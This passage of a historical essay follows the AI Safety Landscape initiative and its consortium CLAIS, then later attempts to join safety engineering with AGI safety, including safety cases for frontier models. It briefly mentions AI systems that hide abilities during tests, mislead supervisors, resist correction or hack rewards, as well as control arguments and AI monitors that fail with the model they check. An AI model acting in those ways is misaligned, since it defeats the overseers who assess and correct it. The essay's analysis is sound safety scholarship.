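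He also worked on a more systematic study of the gaps in AI safety research. In *AI Paradigms and AI Safety*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2020) began by observing that researchers usually study a safety issue within one kind of AI. Interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a system), for example, usually comes up in reinforcement learning, and it is unclear how much of that work applies to other kinds of AI. If the warehouse robot had learned by imitating human drivers, it would have no reward to lose when the supervisor pressed the stop button, so it might never have an incentive to avoid the supervisor.

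The study divided AI paradigms into artefacts and techniques, roughly the kinds of system people build and the methods they use to build them. The team used research papers and media articles from AITopics, a collection run by the AAAI, to examine how safety research was distributed across both. They found that researchers had concentrated heavily on certain paradigms and had not sufficiently anticipated future systems. They recommended that researchers specify which artefacts and techniques a safety issue applies to, so that others can see which combinations nobody has studied.

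Counting documents shows which techniques researchers study, but not whether those are the right ones. Concentrating on a few could be sensible if they carry most of the risk. The criticism is stronger on anticipation, because safety research that starts only after a technique becomes popular will usually come late.

Only two of the five authors, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, were organisers of the initiative, and the study was related work rather than one of its products. It continued a line of research that four of the five had begun in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*. Still, the Landscape needed a way to find gaps that did not depend on who came to a meeting, and a table of safety issues against techniques would have provided one.

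### From the Landscape to CLAIS

AISafety 2020 was postponed from July 2020 to January 2021, so the organisers had no workshop for eleven months and then two within a few weeks. The AISafety proceedings contain eleven session papers and five posters. The Landscape session was the smallest of the four, with only McDermid and Jia's paper.

SafeAI 2021 took place on 8 February, online because of the COVID-19 pandemic. It received 44 submissions, one fewer than in 2020. The committee accepted 13 full papers, one talk and 11 posters, or 56.8 per cent of submissions, compared with 67 per cent in 2020. The programme still covered both safety engineering and AGI safety, with papers on test coverage for neural networks and on automated driving, as well as on agents that can modify themselves and on penalties for side effects.

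The 2021 SafeAI workshop no longer had a Landscape session. All eight organisers of the initiative signed the workshop's preface (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2021, *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)*), but it does not mention the initiative. A year earlier, the same eight people had reported that the workshop supported the initiative. The preface still includes one of the initiative's ideas, listing among the workshop's main questions how measures of capability and generality affect safety.

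The organisers had not dropped the project. The workshop's home page, SafeAI's *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, still included a call for contributions to the AI Safety Landscape initiative. On the closing slide of *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2021) invited the audience to join CLAIS and gave its website address. They wrote its name as the "Consortium of the Landscape on AI Safety", so the wording may not have been settled. Neither the preface nor the slides mention the specification document that the organisers had promised for the spring of 2020, though they could still have written it and released it through the consortium.

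The AISafety workshop that August had no Landscape session either. *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2021* (Espinoza, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) lists sessions on knowledge-based AI, robustness, perception and attacks, and certification. The eight organisers were still editing the proceedings together, now with Gabriel Pedroza of the French atomic energy commission. Espinoza had left the commission for ECSEL, a European partnership that funds electronics research.

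The fullest account of CLAIS comes from a directory of standards organisations sponsored by the law firm Gesmer Updegrove. Its entry, *Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS)* (2021), is dated 10/01/2021, which is probably 1 October, since the firm is American, but could be 10 January. The entry lists the consortium as "Active" and gives its purpose as promoting and developing a "consensus-based knowledge base" that would be online, interactive and continuous.

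The knowledge base was to be divided into structured subareas, each covering terminology, technologies, research gaps and opportunities, resources, the people and groups active in it, and links to other subareas and disciplines. An engineer interested in runtime monitoring, for example, could have looked up what the term means, which tools exist, what they cannot yet do and whom to ask. Participants had discussed much the same tool in New York, but without the directory of researchers. The entry does not mention AGI or the separate entry points for engineers, researchers and regulators. It also names no members and no finished subareas, so it is good evidence of what the consortium intended to build but not of how much it had built.

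## Why the two fields were hard to join, and what later attempts show, 2021 to 2026

None of the organisers seems to have published an account of what happened to the map. The last clear trace of CLAIS is its 2021 directory entry. Four explanations for why the effort faded are plausible. The facts behind them are mostly well documented, but the link from those facts to what happened to the map is inferred in each case.

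### Systems with and without a fixed use

The best-supported explanation for why the fields were hard to join is that engineers assess one system in a defined use, while AGI safety concerns general systems with no defined use. One of the organisers later described this difference at length in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), although the paper is not about the initiative. The paper calls the engineers' approach "downstream" safety, because engineers assess a system where people use it. "Upstream" safety is what developers of general-purpose models do when they test a model's capabilities before anyone has settled what it is for.

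Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people most at risk are maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work. Engineers have tried to assess components without knowing their use, which the car safety standard ISO 26262 provides for. But one of the three had advised on an electric motor that a manufacturer might fit to every wheel, to the rear axle alone or in several other arrangements. Analysing all of these was harder than analysing one actual design, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

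The two fields' vocabularies fit badly, as DeepMind's list of dangerous capabilities shows. The list includes helping a non-expert develop a known biological threat. McDermid and colleagues do not consider such capabilities hazards in the engineering sense. The closest engineering term is a "particular risk", a single failure with far-reaching effects, such as an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. The failure rates are also still as far apart as McDermid and Jia found in 2020, since attempts to get round a model's safeguards succeed tens of per cent of the time in published tests. McDermid and colleagues do not conclude that the models are unacceptably dangerous, because that depends on context, which the tests mostly leave out.

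Five years later, a safety engineer who had helped plan the map still found the two fields hard to line up, though he did not think it was impossible. Engineers often search for hazards with HAZOP, in which a team goes through a design using prompts such as "too much" or "not provided when intended". McDermid and colleagues suggest adding problems that AI researchers have identified, such as reward hacking and distributional shift. A team whose self-driving car had learned on French roads would then ask whether German signs differ in size or meaning, and whether the car might steer dangerously as a result. McDermid and colleagues describe this as speculative, but it is the kind of link that the participants in New York had wanted on the map.

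Timing probably made the difference in approach harder to overcome. In February 2020, some participants doubted that AGI belonged on the map because it was hypothetical. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, companies began building general-purpose models into products, which gave engineers a practical reason to care about systems with no fixed use.

### Similar problems, different solutions

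In May 2019, three months before Macao, the machine learning conference ICLR hosted a workshop called SafeML, which also aimed to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. According to Krakovna (2019), *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, the panellists found overlaps between the two. They said that better ways of seeing inside a model would help with every safety problem. They also said that reward hacking could be viewed as a system finding adversarial examples for its own reward function, which are inputs that fool it as a doctored image fools a classifier. But the panel also heard a warning that solutions "might not transfer well", because a fix for a near-term problem may not be general enough to help with value alignment.

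The warehouse robot's speed limiter is a good example of a solution that does not transfer. But the warning explains disappointing joint research better than it explains an unfinished map. A map can record that two problems are similar and that the remedy for one fails on the other, and many readers would find that useful. However, someone who knows both fields has to check every such link, and there may not have been many such people. Of the 35 papers that SafeML accepted, five were on long-term safety or value alignment, and Krakovna counted 14 on adversarial examples.

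### Too many readers, too little paid time

The organisers wanted one tool for researchers, engineers, regulators and the public, but they wrote in their notes that they had yet to work out its value to each group. There is no record that this stalled the project. York's body of knowledge was for one kind of reader and kept growing, which suggests that a narrower readership may help. But York also had £12 million for its programme, so the large budget may also explain the growth.

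The pandemic could account for a lost year, because the initiative relied on face-to-face meetings twice a year and on commitments from individuals, and the organisers postponed the Yokohama meeting by six months. It does not account for what came after, since SafeAI went ahead online in February 2021 without a Landscape session.

Seven of the eight organisers, all except Ó hÉigeartaigh, kept working together. They signed the summary of the July 2022 workshop in Vienna, *The IJCAI-ECAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pedroza, Chen and colleagues, 2022), and later *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Volunteers could evidently sustain an annual workshop during and after the pandemic, but a knowledge base needs maintenance every month rather than two days of meetings a year. The lack of paid staff therefore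 seems a more likely immediate cause than the pandemic, and the differences between the fields made the unpaid work much larger.

### A review that found more common ground

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review of published papers, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), suggests that the two fields have much in common. They argue that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology, and that splitting it into near-term and long-term problems oversimplifies it. They found that ideas such as corrigibility and adversarial robustness apply to both kinds of problem, especially in reinforcement learning.

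They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, Web of Science and Scopus, up to 1 November 2023. A paper had to contain a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for some stage in a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "deploy". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After screening titles and abstracts and then reading the full texts, they kept 383, or about 14 per cent.

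Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, and the smallest with "undesirable behaviour", which includes agents that resist correction or rewrite their own code. A graph of words that occur together in titles and abstracts had four clusters: human and social concerns, safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning (in which a system learns from labelled examples), and adversarial attacks. They matched each cluster to an older discipline. For example, safe reinforcement learning resembles control theory, and work on noisy data resembles reliability engineering.

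The selection of papers favours this result. They excluded papers whose contributions applied only to a narrow domain, such as cars or medical devices, and much safety engineering is of this kind. They also left out, as they acknowledge, online forums and most preprints, where a good deal of AGI safety research appears. This left mainly the machine learning research between the two fields. The search word "robust" probably also enlarged the group of papers on noisy data, because statisticians and machine learning researchers use it often.

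The review is still decent evidence that many AI researchers work on problems a safety engineer would recognise, but it is poor evidence about whether the two fields collaborate. Two people can both write "robust" without reading each other's work, and counting shared words cannot show whether they have. The clusters are slight evidence against collaboration, since safety assurance falls in the cluster on human and social concerns, while the control of learning agents has its own. Counting joint papers, or citations from one field to the other, would be a better test. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh recorded authors' affiliations but report neither count.

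### Later maps and agendas

Three government-backed groups tried to survey AI safety in 2025, and all aimed for something smaller than a permanent knowledge base.

The National Science Foundation's workshop on the Science of Safe AI, held at the University of Pennsylvania on 26 February, was the closest in spirit to the Macao meeting. It brought together researchers with grants for safe learning-enabled systems, many of them in robotics and control, and a wider group working on AI safety. They split into working groups and produced a research agenda. In the workshop report, Rajeev Alur and colleagues observe that safe operation is clearly critical for autonomous robots, but that safety is less well defined for a chatbot and depends on context. McDermid and colleagues had described the same obstacle a month earlier.

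The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body, set up SAFE, a project across its working groups on the safety and assurance of generative AI. One of its two research areas was technical trustworthiness and data governance. The project issued a mapping in March. A companion report, GPAI's *Assuring AI in 2025* (2025), reviews the work of national AI safety institutes and recommends ways to validate generative models. It therefore covers institutions as much as research, and is more useful to officials than to engineers who have to approve a product.

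The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in May after an international conference in Singapore, is divided into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. A safety engineer could follow this easily because it is close to the order of an engineering project. The Consensus is also directly connected to the initiative through Mallah and Ó hÉigeartaigh. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) lists them among the Consensus's authors, and lists McDermid among the contributors to the International AI Safety Report, a related survey of the evidence. Yet both documents took their definition of a safety case from recent papers by AI researchers rather than from the engineers who had used safety cases for decades.

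Each of these groups could finish its work, because a report or an agenda does not need maintenance. They also wrote mainly for researchers, funders and governments, and did not try to give journalists and engineers their own entry points. This fits the view that the Landscape's form was too ambitious, though official support must also have helped these groups.

Researchers still disagreed on the substance. A workshop at Bielefeld University, "AI Risk and Safety Landscape", brought together computer scientists, philosophers, neuroscientists, mathematicians and social scientists. In *The AI Risk and Safety Landscape*, Koch, Paaßen and Herbert report "surprisingly large disagreement" about which risks are likely and which strategies look promising. They do not mention engineers among the participants.

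### Safety cases for general-purpose models

Writing a safety case is a harder test of whether the two fields fit together than writing a research agenda. An agenda can list topics without connecting them, but each claim in a safety case has to support the one above it.

AI researchers began adapting the method in 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed four kinds of argument for an advanced AI system. The developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that existing controls would prevent one, that the system can be trusted not to cause one, or that a credible AI adviser vouches for it. The paper rated 16 example arguments for practicality, maximum strength and how well they would work for very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) explained how safety cases would fit with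 the policies that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, already had. A safety case assesses one system and could show that its developer had followed its policy, which covers the whole organisation.

McDermid and colleagues were most doubtful about deferring to an AI adviser, because the adviser may fail in the same way as the model it checks. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in 1 task in 100, and its adviser misses 1 harmful attempt in 100. If the two fail independently, 1 task in 10,000 ends in undetected harm. But if they learned from the same data, and the adviser misses about half of the harmful attempts as a result, the figure is about 1 in 200. Engineers call this a common mode failure and have long experience of designing against it.

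Engineers at York, including McDermid, then produced a structure for both fields. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the safety case into four linked arguments. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The top argument is ethical and concerns who benefits from the system and who bears the risk. Below it is an argument about the whole system in its setting. This rests on the other two arguments, one about single-purpose AI models and one about general-purpose models. A system may contain either kind or both.

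Suppose the warehouse replaced its route planner with a general-purpose language model. The system argument would still rely on the speed limiter and the brakes to protect people at corners. The argument about the model would cover risks the limiter cannot prevent, such as the model misleading its supervisors or helping an intruder attack the company's network. An engineer could write the first argument, an AGI safety researcher could supply evidence for the second, and the structure would show where one depends on the other.

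Habli and colleagues also propose a sensible way to handle capabilities that have no context. They note that a model's knowledge of biological threats harms people only if someone has the motive and resources to use it, so a claim about that capability already contains assumptions about society. But they accept that some behaviour, such as hiding abilities during tests, is worrying in any setting. They propose that developers show with high confidence that the model does not exhibit such behaviour, rather than label it safe or unsafe, and assess the safety risk once they know how the model will be used.

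This is the most convincing attempt so far to join the two fields, and it was meant for almost as wide a readership as the Landscape, from regulators to the general public. A document of limited scope can evidently work for a broad audience. However, its least developed part is the argument for general-purpose models, which York adapted from a proposal by Clymer and colleagues. York noted that such arguments had yet to receive independent scrutiny. There is also no robust evidence that safety cases make systems safer, as York concedes. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft showed how they can become mere paperwork.

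### The engineers' objections

A year later Feakins and colleagues, also at York, criticised the AI researchers' versions more sharply, mainly for their timing. An engineer starts a safety case at the beginning of development and updates it until the system is retired, but most frontier AI proposals concentrated on the decision to deploy a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices engineers made throughout its design, and tests confirm only part of this. A developer who tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong has a much weaker argument that it is safe.

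They also found smaller faults. In one template, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is sufficient. They also thought the definition of harm was arbitrary. Clymer and colleagues had set the threshold for catastrophe at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and it is unclear whether a badly specified goal counts as a hazard if the harm falls below that threshold.

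Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite, so even a tiny probability would make the risk infinite. They suggest the British rule that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a developer may stop adding precautions when further ones would cost grossly more than they are worth. But if the severity is infinite, no precaution can cost too much, so a developer following the rule could never stop adding them.

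The AI researchers had anticipated part of the criticism. Clymer and colleagues had said that their framework could also apply to decisions about whether to continue training, and researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute had discussed a separate safety case for pretraining, the first stage of training. Feakins and colleagues replied that separate cases would break up an assessment that has to cover the whole system. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought safety cases would harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The York engineers answered that collecting evidence throughout development is the purpose of a safety case, and that they too had long worried about "paper safety".

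The engineers also disagreed among themselves. Clymer and colleagues wanted a second team to write a "risk case" against the developer's safety case. McDermid, Jia and Habli thought this might have "considerable merit". A year later, Feakins, Morgan and Habli wrote that the UK Ministry of Defence had reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

### OpenAI's move towards safety cases

By late 2026 a leading developer had moved closer to the safety engineers' position on timing. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its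 developers' intentions. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate controls for each stage from research to public release. Researchers keep models in isolated environments, staff use involves alignment tests and close monitoring, and public release adds protection against misuse. These controls cover more of a system's life than most 2024 proposals did. However, OpenAI chooses them itself, whereas an airliner needs an outside regulator's approval.
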